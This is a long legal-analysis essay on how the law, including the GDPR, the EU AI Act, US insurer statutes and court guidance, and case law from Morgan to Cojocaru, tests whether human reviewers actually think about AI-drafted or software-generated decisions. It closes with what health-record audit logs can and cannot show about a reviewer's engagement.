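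The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, has more specific guidance on AI. The ICO says reviewers should weigh and interpret a recommendation, and consider all the available input data and other relevant factors. If they routinely agree with the system and cannot demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its outputs, their decisions may count as solely automated. This comes close to requiring proof, because a reviewer's decisions could count as solely automated even if she did think about each case but had no evidence of it. The ICO first wrote this guidance before the 2025 Act, so a court interpreting the new definition might not follow it in every detail.

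### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The main duties in the EU AI Act concern high-risk AI systems. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it. A software company might be the provider of a scan-reading tool and a hospital its deployer.

Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the official online copy of the provision, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people whom the deployer assigns to oversight must be in a position to:

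- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- stop the system.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act mostly lists things a human overseer must be able to do. According to Baum and Laux, this oversight differs in structure from the human involvement that lawyers read into GDPR Article 22. The overseer can change what happens, but the process runs without her and doesn't require her sign-off.

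The person who oversees an AI system may not be the person who signs the decision. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) give the example of software that flags possible bleeding on head scans. They treat the radiologist who reviews the flags as part of the task, and a senior radiologist who audits the diagnoses as overseeing it. They also accept that a radiologist correcting an AI-generated report can be an overseer in real time. A hospital could therefore organise oversight well and still have little evidence of how the signing radiologist reached her conclusion.

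The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically, so that providers and deployers can identify risks and monitor how the system works. The log must identify the people who verified a result only if the system is used for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Logs from a tool that reads scans or drafts judgments need not name the radiologist or judge, or show what they did.

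Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer such as a hospital or court must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. It must also suspend use of the system if it has reason to think that using it as instructed may create a risk, as the Act defines it, to health, safety or fundamental rights. Courts must also tell people that they are subject to a high-risk system. This duty covers the stand-alone uses listed in Annex III of the Act, but not medical devices as such. In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems*, a legal commentary, finds that the Act clearly requires oversight in general but is much less clear about users' particular duties.

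### Which dates apply to courts and hospitals

None of these three articles applies to courts or hospitals yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). According to the recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), companies faced a heavier burden than expected because technical standards were late and member states were slow to prepare.

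The EU AI Act's high-risk rules apply to courts from 2 December 2027, because Annex III lists judicial uses. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* classifies a tool as high-risk if it analyses the facts and drafts a judgment, or selects precedents by analysing the facts of a case. Transcription software is outside the category. A tool that only polishes a judge's own prose is exempt even if it falls within the category. A tool that compares a finished draft with the file and points out factual questions the judge may have missed is also exempt, provided it does not suggest answers. These examples depend on what a system is intended to do, so it is less clear how the Act would treat an intern who uses a general chatbot to research an order.

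The AI Act's high-risk rules apply to medical devices from 2 August 2028. Most diagnostic software is automatically high-risk because the device rules already require an outside body to assess it, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. This may change. In December 2025 the Commission proposed making the device rules the main framework and applying the AI Act to devices only to a limited extent. Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform* described that proposal as still under debate in September 2026.

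Under the final text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, the duties apply to a system already in use before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change. A court that adopts a drafting tool in 2027 and leaves it unchanged could therefore have until 2030 to comply.

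### Does Article 14 require proof that oversight took place?

Lawyers and compliance specialists disagree about whether a hospital must be able to show that a radiologist oversaw an AI system in a particular case, or only that she could have. An example is a hospital that trains its radiologists, gives them enough time and puts a clear "reject" button beside each of the system's flags, where one radiologist signs forty seconds after a flag appears.

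The narrower view rests on the law's wording. Providers must build systems that people can oversee, and deliver them so that overseers "are enabled" to understand and override them. The law explicitly requires checking for remote biometric identification. Two competent people must separately verify and confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses, and the log must identify both people. The law has no equivalent rule for scans or draft judgments, which suggests that the legislators left it out on purpose.

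The broader view starts from the purpose of Article 14, which is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A radiologist who could reject a wrong flag but never looks at the scan does not prevent the harm it could cause. Gaube and colleagues consider oversight effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe, and they warn that poor design can create an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the means to prevent harm. Baum and Laux likewise hold that the law requires people to be genuinely prepared and able to intervene, which is more than being in a position to do so.

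Compliance specialists tend to read the broader view as requiring records. The IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, wants a named reviewer with authority to decide, set criteria for when she should intervene, an escalation route, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. It does not count an organisational chart as an oversight control. In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a discussion on a European Commission forum, Phiri (2026) asks whether a hospital could show six months later what a clinician saw when she overrode the AI, which model version produced the recommendation, and whether she could still have intervened. Another participant, Royce Priem, replies that some of these facts are lost unless software captures them at the moment of decision, and predicts that the Act will make the ability to reconstruct decisions in this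 way the real standard. These are users' opinions, not the Commission's, and Phiri promotes her own framework for recording decisions.

I think the narrower view fits the text better, but the hospital still needs evidence of what its radiologists do. If they accepted every one of 300 flags that later proved wrong, the hospital would struggle to argue that people can oversee the system effectively, however good the button is, because past conduct is evidence of ability. That evidence can come from many cases taken together, so even Gaube and colleagues' test of reduced harm does not obviously require proof for each scan. The Commission has to issue guidelines on applying Articles 12, 14 and 26, and these guidelines may settle how much a deployer must record.

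### US health insurers

Two US states have rules about judgement itself. The rules concern utilisation review, in which a health insurer decides whether a treatment is medically necessary before paying for it.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars AI and other software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may decide whether care is medically necessary. The reviewer must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The software must not base its determination solely on data about groups, and state regulators may inspect the software.

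Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect in July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to review each case individually before the insurer refuses a claim or prior authorisation on grounds of medical necessity. In that review, the director must exercise independent medical judgment and may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source, including a nurse or a computer.

Suppose software recommends refusing a patient's spinal scan because most people with similar back pain recover without one, but her doctor has written a letter reporting that she is losing feeling in one leg. In California, the reviewer must take the letter into account, so an inspector can check whether it was in the file and whether the refusal addresses it. In Arizona, the director must form her own view, which requires judgement more directly but is harder to check. The word "solely" also leaves room for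 a director to skim the letter and then follow the software's recommendation.

Both states' rules mainly cover refusals. If software recommends an unnecessary operation and the insurer pays, neither rule does much to make a physician think about the recommendation.

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' organisation, wants similar protection more widely. TechTarget's *AMA takes aim at AI prior auth* reports that its 2026 annual meeting adopted policies opposing the use of autonomous or semi-autonomous AI to replace physician review of coverage decisions. The AMA also wants insurers to disclose how their tools work and whether a qualified physician reviewed the decision. It will press for audits of AI review tools every year and after significant changes to a model, its training data or clinical guidelines. These policies commit the AMA to lobbying but do not bind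 insurers. The audits would examine the software, so a tool could pass even if the physician using it approved every refusal without reading it.

### What a lawyer's signature certifies

A lawyer's signature has a more definite meaning than a radiologist's. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs or files a paper in a US federal court certifies, to the best of her knowledge "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that her legal arguments have support in existing law or in a serious argument for changing it. She also certifies that her factual claims have evidence behind them, or are likely to after further investigation, and that she is not filing for an improper purpose such as harassment.

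The Rule 11 certificate covers the inquiry as well as the result. A lawyer who sincerely believes that a chatbot's citations are real, but never looks them up, has probably broken the rule. Even if every citation is real, she has skipped the inquiry, but nobody is likely to find out. The rule doesn't require her to keep notes of her research, so she usually has to account for it only after an error, when a judge orders her to explain what she did.

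The American Bar Association advises in Formal Opinion 512 (July 2024) that how much a lawyer should check an AI's output depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large set of contracts need not reread them all if she has already tested the tool on a smaller set and found its summaries accurate. Before filing anything in court, however, she must review the AI's output, including its legal analysis and citations, and correct any errors. She may not rely on the tool alone for work that calls for professional judgement. The opinion interprets the association's model rules and is advisory, because each state sets the binding rules for its own lawyers.

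In the contract example, a lawyer can responsibly rely on a summary she hasn't checked. The earlier test of the tool would then be the evidence of her care, and a log showing that she never opened contract number 212 would not count against her.

### What courts ask of judges

Rule 11 binds the people who file papers, not the judge who signs an order. Most of the current rules for judges are guidance from within the judiciary.

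In England and Wales, guidance for judges makes them personally responsible for material produced in their name and tells them to check AI output before using it. Under the same guidance, judges generally do not have to describe the research or preparation behind a judgment. The US federal judiciary's interim guidance of July 2025 advises courts to verify AI-generated content independently and cautions against delegating core judicial functions, such as deciding cases, to AI. It lets individual courts set their own policies.

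The High Court of Kerala, in India, adopted a stricter policy for the state's district courts in July 2025. Judges and staff may use only approved AI tools, and may never use AI to arrive at findings, relief, orders or judgments. They must verify the tools' output. Courts must keep a detailed record of every use, including which tool was used and how a person verified its output.

Kerala therefore demands proof where England and Wales mostly rely on the judge's responsibility. A Kerala register might show that a clerk used an approved tool to translate a witness statement and that a translator checked it. But an entry reading "verified by judge" depends on the honesty of whoever wrote it. And because the policy bans AI from the decision itself, the person most likely to break it has the strongest reason to leave the entry out. (Appeals that challenge whether a judge really decided a case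 raise separate questions, which courts have developed through case law.)

### What an inspector could ask for

Few of these rules specify what evidence would show compliance. The table lists what I think an inspector, or a court hearing a complaint, could reasonably request. Some of this evidence may not exist, and a lawyer may be able to withhold her research notes as confidential work product.

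| Rule | Main demand | Evidence to request |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | Proof of how the system operated | Sample logs, and a demonstration that they capture relevant events |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Ability to intervene | Instructions, screen designs, and a test in which a user rejects an output or stops the system |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Ability to intervene, with some proof | Overseers' names, training, authority and workload; six months of logs; notices to affected people where required |
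| GDPR, Article 22 | Judgement, as regulators interpret it | The impact assessment, the data reviewers see, and how often decisions follow the output |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | Judgement | The same material, plus reviewers' accounts of cases in which they agreed with the system |
| California SB 1120 | Judgement on specified information | The reviewer's licence and specialty, the patient's file, the reasons for refusal, and the software |
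| Arizona HB 2175 | Independent judgement | The medical director's notes on each refusal and the time she spent on it |
| AMA policies | Physician review (not binding) | A statement of whether a physician reviewed the case, and audits of the tool |
| Rule 11 and ABA Opinion 512 | Reasonable inquiry and verification | Research history, copies of the cited cases, and any earlier tests of the tool |
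| Guidance for judges in England and Wales | Personal responsibility | Usually little beyond the judgment and its reasons |
| US federal courts' interim guidance | Independent verification | Any local court policy, and notes of who checked the citations |
| Kerala policy | Verification and proof | The register of AI use, compared with the case file |

Much of this evidence concerns working arrangements rather than a particular decision. A radiologist has her training certificate whether or not she examined Tuesday's scan, so by the likelihood test it barely changes the probability that she did. Her notes on that scan, or her answers to questions about it, could change that probability much more.

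Some inspectors will be able to ask such questions. The Omnibus lets officials of the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, enter premises, copy records and ask staff to explain facts and documents orally. But that power covers only certain systems, mainly those a company builds on its own general-purpose model or on one made by another company in its group. National authorities will supervise most hospitals and courts that use AI, and how closely they question a radiologist will depend partly on powers and habits that differ by country.

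## How do courts judge whether a judge or official thought for themselves?

Long before software could draft a judgment, ministers signed findings written by their staff, and judges signed orders drafted by clerks or the winning side's lawyers. Some losing parties complained that the signer had never considered their case. Courts therefore had to decide what those parties must prove and what questions they could ask.

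### The Morgan cases

In June 1933 the US Secretary of Agriculture set maximum fees for the agents who bought and sold livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. His order cited "careful consideration of the entire record". The agents brought fifty lawsuits, alleging that he had not heard or read any of the evidence, had not read their briefs, and knew about the case only from talking to his staff. An acting secretary had heard the oral argument but took no responsibility for the decision.

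In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the US Supreme Court held that market agents could have an order by the Secretary of Agriculture set aside if they proved that he had not considered the evidence himself. The statute required a "full hearing", and Chief Justice Hughes wrote that "the one who decides must hear". Courts treated the Secretary's findings of fact as conclusive on the assumption that he had looked at the evidence and conscientiously drawn his conclusions from it. The order's own statement that he had done so did not settle the matter, since officials could then satisfy the law "by mere assertion". An examiner could take the evidence and competent subordinates could sift and analyse it, but the Secretary had to consider and appraise it himself.

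The Secretary then testified that he had read parts of the record, which contained about 10,000 pages of testimony and over 1,000 pages of statistics, to get the general idea. He had also read the agents' briefs and a transcript of the argument at home, and held several meetings with officials. The Bureau of Animal Industry, which had conducted the government's side of the case, wrote 180 findings, and he signed them after changing a few of the rates. When a lawyer asked whether the order was his independent conclusion, he said it was and described it as his "own independent reactions" to what the Bureau's staff had found. A radiologist who agrees with an AI's flag could describe her report in much the same way.

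In 1938 the US Supreme Court assumed that the Secretary had understood the evidence well enough, and agreed with the government that courts should not probe his mental processes if he had given the required hearing. The Court struck down the order because the agents did not see the Bureau's findings until the order arrived, so they had no chance to contest them.

The Secretary issued a new order in 1939, and the agents' lawyers questioned him at length in court about how much of the record he had studied and why he had disregarded a memorandum that favoured their clients. In 1941 the US Supreme Court ruled that he "should never have been subjected to this examination". Justice Frankfurter reasoned that questioning a judge in this way would be "destructive of judicial responsibility", and that administrators deserved the same protection. The rule also has a practical justification, because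 if every loser could cross-examine the judge, many trials would lead to a second trial about how much the judge had read.

In *KFC National Management Corp. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1974), the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit summed up the Morgan cases as requiring the people legally responsible for a decision to actually make it, while leaving how they do so largely beyond the courts' scrutiny. Courts have also refused litigants access to staff memos and preliminary drafts. They will look further if a litigant first produces evidence of impropriety, but she has to find it without the testimony and papers most likely to contain it. In *Franklin Savings v. Ryan* (1991), an appeals court confirmed that federal courts have kept to the 1941 rule except in extraordinary circumstances.

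The KFC case is one of the few in which a litigant successfully challenged how officials had made a decision. The company asked the labour board to review a disputed union election, and the board refused in a telegram sent "By direction of the Board". The law required a panel of three members, at least two of whom had to take part. KFC alleged that only one had done so. The appeals court ordered the board to state who had participated, and a board official swore that one member had attended while staff assistants cast votes for the other two. The board's lawyer conceded there was no proof the absent members had considered the case. The court refused to enforce the board's order against the company.

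KFC won because the court could establish who had voted without asking anyone what they were thinking. If the two members had turned up and voted without opening the file, the board's sworn statement would have looked proper. Under the Morgan cases, courts can discover that an official took no part in a decision, but they have very little chance of discovering that she rubber-stamped it.

### Judgments copied from one side

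When a judge copies a litigant's submissions, the other side can compare the judgment with the submissions and doesn't need to question the judge. In the best-known case, from British Columbia, Monica Cojocaru's uterus ruptured during labour and her son suffered permanent brain damage. She and her son sued three doctors, a nurse and the hospital, and the trial judge found all five liable and awarded about $4 million.

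The trial judge took 321 of his judgment's 368 paragraphs, or 87%, from the plaintiffs' written closing submissions without acknowledgment. *SCC Greenlights Judicial Borrowing*, a comment on the case by the law firm Bennett Jones, counts only 47 paragraphs in his own words. The provincial Court of Appeal ordered a new trial because it was not satisfied that he had reached his own conclusions.

The Supreme Court of Canada's *Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital and Health Center* (2013) reversed that ruling. The court treated copying as a question of whether the process was fair, separate from whether the judge got the answer right. It presumed that judges act with integrity and impartiality. To rebut that presumption, the person complaining must show that the copying would convince a reasonable, well-informed observer that the judge never engaged with the evidence and arguments or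 reached an independent decision. Copying and failing to credit the source are bad practice in most situations, but neither is enough on its own to rebut the presumption.

The judgment passed this test because the judge had departed from the plaintiffs' text. He rejected some of their submissions, discussed a number of issues himself, stated his final conclusions in his own words, and changed the amount of damages they had asked for. This fits the likelihood test, since a judge who pasted in a submission without thinking would be unlikely to change the damages. The change is good evidence of engagement, however many copied paragraphs surround it. It is weaker evidence about the other issues, because a judge can think hard about damages and still accept everything he reads about the cause of an injury.

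The Supreme Court then examined the merits and dismissed the claims against four of the five defendants. It found, for example, that the nurse's slow response had not caused the injury, because nobody could have delivered the baby in time to prevent it. The judge had also misunderstood the evidence about one of the doctors. Copying may have contributed to these errors, but judges who write their own reasons also make mistakes about causation. The four defendants escaped liability because they showed errors in the judge's decision, although they had failed to show that he had not thought for himself.

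Workload seems to have influenced the court. York University's *Supreme Court of Canada condones copying in Cojocaru* (2013) calls the result "hardly surprising" given that judges are short of time and resources. Canadian Lawyer's *Licence to copy?* quotes Chief Justice McLachlin's remark that "judges are busy". In the same article, the Toronto lawyer James Morton predicts that the ruling will lead to more cutting and pasting.

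England's Court of Appeal dealt with a similar complaint in the same month. The broker IG Markets had sued a father and son, the Crinions, over large debts they ran up trading contracts for differences, which are bets on price movements. Kingsley Napley's *Court of Appeal criticises first-instance judgment for “plagiarism” of Counsel’s closing submissions* (2013) reports that the trial judge copied almost all of his judgment word for word from the closing submissions of the broker's lawyer. According to The Irish Times' *Dublin father and son lose London appeal over share dealing losses*, the Crinions' lawyers argued that whether the judge had really considered the case was "of its nature unknowable", so the impression his judgment gave was what mattered. Lord Justice Underhill called the copying "thoroughly bad practice" but did not accept that the judge had failed to assess the merits independently,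 and the Crinions lost their appeal.

The English ruling puts more emphasis on what a judge must show. According to the New Law Journal's *IG Markets Ltd v Crinion and another* (2013), a judge may rely heavily on one side's submissions, with proper acknowledgement, but must make it clear that he has fully considered the opposing submissions and used his own judgement. The Canadian court also recommends that judges set out both sides' positions and explain their conclusions in their own words. In both countries, the winner kept the judgment even though the judge fell short of good practice. Chong (2022), in *Justice Shortchanged?*, treats the problem as one of judicial ethics and finds that the other litigant has grounds for complaint even if the judge credits the source.

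### An Australian letter that nobody had decided to send

A court can also hold that an official who never thought about a question made no decision on it. The Full Federal Court of Australia did so in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* in 2018.

Pintarich owed tax and a large amount of interest. A tax officer entered some details into a program that generated a letter from a template. The letter stated that the office would accept a lump sum of about A$839,000 and that this included the interest. The officer did not check the letter before it went out. Pintarich paid the sum, but the tax office later told him that the letter was a mistake and that he still owed interest.

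Two of the three judges sided with the tax office. In their view, a decision needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. The letter was the outward act, but the officer had never reached a conclusion about waiving the interest, so there was no decision for Pintarich to rely on.

Justice Kerr dissented. He argued that the legal idea of a decision could not stay fixed while technology changed how officials decide, and that some decisions now involve no human thought. The agency had the power to decide and had sent what any reader would take for a decision. He thought that letting the agency disown it later, by pointing to what had gone on in an official's head, would be unfair and would undermine basic principles of administrative law.

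The stockyard agents wanted to escape an order by proving that nobody had thought about their case. The person challenging a decision usually makes that argument, but in *Pintarich* the government made it, and the officer's inattention hurt the citizen. An agency also knows far more than an outsider about what its staff did, so it can more easily use a rule that depends on their mental processes.

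The majority's test would probably not help someone who received an AI-drafted refusal that an official had rubber-stamped, because it requires a mental process but sets no standard for its quality. An official who glances at a draft and clicks "approve" has, in a sense, concluded that the draft can go out. Legislation can also remove the requirement for a mental process. Australia's Migration Act, for instance, lets the minister arrange for computer programs to make certain decisions and treats the results as the minister's own.

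### Canadian visa officers and Chinook

Canada's immigration department has used a tool called Chinook since 2018 to summarise visa applications and help officers process them faster. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes complaints from immigration lawyers that officers sometimes relied on the summary instead of the full file, and that refusals used standard templates with little connection to the applicant's evidence. The department says that Chinook is an Excel-based tool, not AI, and makes no decisions. A separate system sorts temporary visa applications by risk level before officers handle them.

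The Federal Court considered the immigration department's Chinook software in *Haghshenas v Canada* (2023). An officer had refused a work permit to an Iranian businessman who wanted to start a lift and escalator business, because the officer was not satisfied that he would leave Canada at the end of his stay. The businessman argued that the decision was the product of software and that he could not know how reliable the software was. Justice Brown dismissed the case. He accepted that AI had assembled some of the input (the department denies that Chinook is AI) but found that a visa officer had made the decision. He held that the court had to ask whether the process was fair and the decision reasonable on the record, regardless of whether anyone had used AI, and wrote that to hold otherwise would "elevate process over substance".

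This is a sensible answer to an applicant who objects to software as such. It is less helpful to one who suspects that the officer read only the summary. Suppose she submitted bank statements showing ample savings, and the refusal states in stock wording that her finances are insufficient. She can argue that the decision is unreasonable because it ignores the statements. But if the stock wording fits her case, the refusal may be reasonable on its face even though the officer never opened the file. The court in *Haghshenas* also relied on an officer being the named decision-maker, whereas in 1936 the US justices had refused to treat the official account of who considered what as conclusive. Evidence may explain the difference, because Haghshenas could point to the tool but not to anything the officer had failed to read.

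Applicants have little information about how officers reach their decisions. Das and colleagues compared the government's published assessment of the triage system with discussions among applicants on Reddit. The official documents emphasised transparency and safeguards, while applicants tried to work out the reasons for decisions by comparing experiences. Such comparisons may show that many people received the same paragraph, but a careful officer may also reuse a paragraph when the same problem recurs.

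### AI-drafted orders on appeal

The two US judges who withdrew orders in 2025 disclosed more about their review process than courts usually learn. Judge Wingate told Senator Grassley that drafts in his chambers normally go through several levels of review, including software that checks citations. His July 20 order did not go through this review. He said he would now require a second independent review, with printed copies of the cited cases attached. Judge Neals wrote that his chambers already banned generative AI for research and drafting, that an intern had broken the ban, and that the opinion had gone out before its usual review. He had told staff about the ban orally and has since put it in writing.

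These admissions are remarkable in light of the Morgan cases, because a litigant would normally have no way to make a judge explain how an unreviewed draft was issued under his name. Here a senator asked, after lawyers had exposed the errors. But the letters are the judges' own accounts, and nobody cross-examined either judge. The letters also explain how the errors escaped review, but they do not establish how closely each judge would have read the draft if it had gone through the normal process.

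Robinson reported that the Fifth Circuit vacated an injunction in Wingate's case and reassigned the case. The appeal concerned this later injunction, not the withdrawn order. Reassignment also does not amount to a finding that a judge failed to think. Under the Fifth Circuit's precedents, a case can be reassigned to preserve the appearance of justice, or because of doubt that the first judge could put his earlier views aside.

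The Georgia case *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025) is closer to the older disputes about copying. A woman asked a court to reopen her divorce, and the trial judge refused in an order that her former husband's lawyer had apparently drafted. The order cited two cases that did not exist. The state's Court of Appeals suspected generative AI, vacated the order and fined the lawyer $2,500. The false citations were reason enough to send the case back, so the court did not need to decide how much thought the trial judge had given it.

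Indian courts have disagreed about how much it matters when a judge relies on false authorities. A trial judge in Andhra Pradesh relied on non-existent rulings supplied by an AI tool, and the state's High Court let the order stand because it considered the underlying legal principles correct. When the Supreme Court of India took up the matter in early 2026, it stressed that it was concerned more with how the judge had decided the case than with the result, and it described reliance on fake rulings as misconduct, not just a mistake. Like the Canadian court in *Cojocaru*, it treated the judge's process separately from the correctness of the result, but it was far less forgiving.

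Colombia's Constitutional Court addressed most directly whether a judge had thought for himself. In 2023 a judge in Cartagena, deciding whether an autistic child's family should be exempt from medical fees, put questions to ChatGPT and reproduced the answers in his judgment. In 2024 the Constitutional Court found no breach of due process, because he had used the chatbot only after reaching and justifying his own decision. That is a good test in principle, since a conclusion formed beforehand cannot have come from the chatbot. But the order of a written judgment is poor evidence of when a judge reached his conclusion, because he can read the chatbot's answer and then put his own reasons before it on the page.

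### Does the law on copying carry over to AI drafts?

A judge who signs an AI draft resembles the judge in *Cojocaru* because somebody or something else wrote most of the words. Under existing law, that would not be enough to overturn the judgment. Courts would presume that the judge had considered the case, and the losing side would need to show that a reasonable observer would conclude she had not.

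The AI draft may even look better than a copied submission. It need not come from someone paid to argue for one side, and judges have long signed drafts prepared by clerks. The 1936 ruling expressly allowed subordinates to analyse evidence. But the three kinds of draft differ in ways that affect what anyone can find out afterwards:

| | Winning side's submission | Clerk's draft | AI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
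| Who answers for the text before the judge adopts it | A named lawyer with duties to the court | An employee whom the judge can question | Possibly nobody, if staff pass it on unchecked |
| Whether the losing side could reply to it | Usually | Usually not | Usually not |
| Whether outsiders can compare it with the judgment | Yes, if it is in the court file | Rarely, because drafts are confidential | Only if someone kept it and the court releases it |

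The missing opponent matters most when a draft contains something new. Suppose a tenant sues over a damp flat. The judge gives both sides' briefs to an AI system, which drafts a judgment dismissing the claim because the tenant reported the damp too late. Neither lawyer had raised the point. In *Cojocaru*, the hospital had at least been able to answer the arguments the judge copied. The tenant first sees the argument about late reporting after she has lost, like the stockyard agents in 1938. They won without proving anything about the Secretary's thinking, and the tenant might do the same by arguing that she never had a chance to respond. A judge could avoid the problem by sending both sides a tentative ruling before the hearing, as some California courts do. Their replies might expose a bad argument, although the judge would still have to read them.

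A court also has trouble judging independence when it has no source text to compare with the decision. The Canadian court could see the judge's independence because it knew which paragraphs were the plaintiffs' and which were his. Sir Stephen Sedley, who sat on the *Crinion* appeal, observed that information technology had made copying both seductively easy to do and embarrassingly easy to demonstrate. A chatbot's draft is just as easy to adopt but much harder to trace. If nobody kept the draft, a reader cannot tell a sentence that the judge wrote after an hour's thought from one that she left untouched.

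AI also weakens the kind of evidence that the English court asked for. A passage that fairly sets out the loser's arguments and answers each of them used to take some work. Suppose, with invented figures, that 95% of judgments by engaged judges contained such a passage, compared with 40% of judgments by unengaged ones. If 70% of judges were engaged, finding the passage would raise the probability of engagement to about 85%. Now suppose that every judge has a tool that writes the passage on request, and it appears in 95% of both groups' judgments. Finding it would leave the probability at 70%. Linna and Linna (2025), in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, hold that each step of a judicial decision must be open to scrutiny by the parties through the appeal courts. An appeal court can still scrutinise whether the written steps are sound, but it learns less from them about whether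 the judge took those steps herself. (Whether written reasons reflect anyone's actual thinking is also a question for psychology.)

So far, invented citations have provided some of the missing evidence. They are strong evidence that nobody checked the draft properly, and a lawyer can find them without access to the judge. But they reveal only careless use of tools that invent citations. If the tools stop inventing cases, or if software removes the fake ones before the order is issued, a judge could sign a draft without reading it and the losing side would have no evidence of it.

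Courts would then be relying mainly on the presumption of integrity. The presumption is partly a policy that protects judges' independence and stops losing parties from reopening every case, and those reasons still apply when AI writes the draft. It is also partly an assumption about how judges behave, which courts formed when even a judge who copied had to choose what to copy. Courts could keep the policy and still ask for more evidence. In *KFC*, the appeals court obtained a sworn statement of who had voted, but did not question any board member about their reasons. A court could similarly ask whether AI wrote a draft, who checked it, and what the judge changed. The judge's changes would be the most informative, as they were in *Cojocaru*, but revealing them would mean disclosing the draft, and US courts have generally not let litigants obtain preliminary drafts.

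## What can an audit trail show?

An audit trail can show some of what a professional did. It is a time-stamped log in which software automatically records who opened, changed or approved what. Every certified electronic health record system in the United States has to keep one so that hospitals can find out who has looked at a patient's file.

*Opportunities to use electronic health record audit logs to improve cancer care* (Huilgol, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2022) lists four things that an audit log stores about each event: the user, the patient's record, the action and the time. An entry might show that a certain radiologist opened a certain patient's CT scan at 08:14:14. Hospitals first used these entries to investigate security breaches. Researchers now also use them to study how doctors work, because a log covers thousands of cases without anyone having to time doctors in person.

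### From clicks to minutes

An audit log records the time of each action, and researchers have to infer how long the work took. If a doctor opens a letter at 09:00 and next clicks on something at 09:03, she may have read for three minutes or left the room. Researchers have to decide how long a gap can be before they stop counting it as work.

Rule, Melnick and Apathy (2022), in *Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records*, reviewed 102 studies and found that researchers and software companies define active time very differently. Epic, a large supplier of health-record software, counts time as active only while the gaps between clicks or keystrokes are shorter than five seconds. Its competitor Cerner accepts gaps of up to 45 seconds, and also counts any minute with enough typing, clicking or mouse movement. Researchers who worked from raw logs mostly chose cut-offs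 between 30 seconds and five minutes.

The choice can change the result completely. Suppose a doctor opens a long discharge letter and clicks 4, 34, 64, 68 and 188 seconds later. The gaps are 4, 30, 30, 4 and 120 seconds, and her reading time depends on which of them count:

| Gaps that count as active | Reading time |
|---|---|
| Under 5 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Under 45 seconds | 68 seconds |
| Under 5 minutes | 188 seconds |

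The log would be identical whether she spent the last two minutes on a difficult paragraph, which would make the longest figure right, or went to fetch a coffee, which would make 68 seconds closer.

Huilgol and colleagues point out that logged time can be too long when a doctor leaves a session open to see a patient, or too short when she has several windows open at once. Rule and colleagues found warnings of underestimates in 17 of the studies they reviewed, for instance because people read without touching the keyboard. A strict inactivity cut-off makes engagement harder to detect, because it removes the long pauses in which a doctor may be reading closely.

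Only eight of the 102 studies reported checking their measures against another source. Most compared the log with location data or with doctors' reports of their own hours or working relationships. One compared login times with screen recordings. None of the eight tested whether logged time reflects attention.

### The order of steps

Logs can also show what a person did next, which is sometimes more useful than how long they took. In *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs*, Amroze, Field and colleagues (2019) studied 799 safety alerts sent to the electronic inboxes of 75 primary care physicians in Massachusetts. The alerts concerned the medicines of older patients who had just left hospital. To learn what the log's codes meant, a physician opened alerts for simulated patients and clicked through their records while a data manager looked for the resulting log entries.

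The researchers could follow the physician's next steps for 616 alerts. After 208 of them (34%), the physician immediately opened the patient's record and spent an average of 106 seconds on that patient, including the time the alert was on screen. The other alerts stayed on screen for 26 seconds on average, and half of them for 15 seconds or less.

Physicians may have ignored fewer than two-thirds of the alerts. When Amroze and colleagues extended the window to the end of the following day and included alerts that a physician's colleague had opened first, they found that the physician had done something in the patient's record after another 330 of the 799 alerts. Some physicians had perhaps read an alert between appointments and come back to it later. The remaining 261 alerts led to no recorded action, but most of the alerts in the study only gave information, and a physician could read one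 and reasonably decide that nothing needed doing.

Physicians went straight to the record after 28% of the alerts that only gave information, 47% of those that recommended a test and 55% of those that recommended a change in medication. These differences are fairly good evidence that physicians as a group read the alerts, because they could hardly have responded to content they hadn't noticed, but they don't show which physicians read which alerts.

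### Thought and talk away from the screen

Suppose a radiologist is unsure about a flagged artery and phones the emergency department. The doctor there tells her which arm is weak, and she realises that the artery is on the wrong side of the brain to explain the weakness. The call is the best evidence that she engaged with the case, but the log would show only a gap between two clicks, and a cut-off that treats gaps over five seconds as idle time would delete it.

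Researchers complain about this kind of omission. In the review by Rule and colleagues, researchers acknowledged in 22 studies that logs leave out work done outside the health record, in 15 that other methods are needed to understand why people did what they did, and in 13 that logs may be too coarse for complex work. A log also attributes everything to whoever has logged in, so if a colleague spots the problem on the radiologist's screen, the entry carries the radiologist's name.

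Huilgol and colleagues suggest that the pattern of information a doctor looks at can serve as a proxy for her decision-making. It is a reasonable proxy for what she had the chance to know but a poor one for how she reasoned about it, because two radiologists can open the same images in the same order while only one of them is thinking about the patient.

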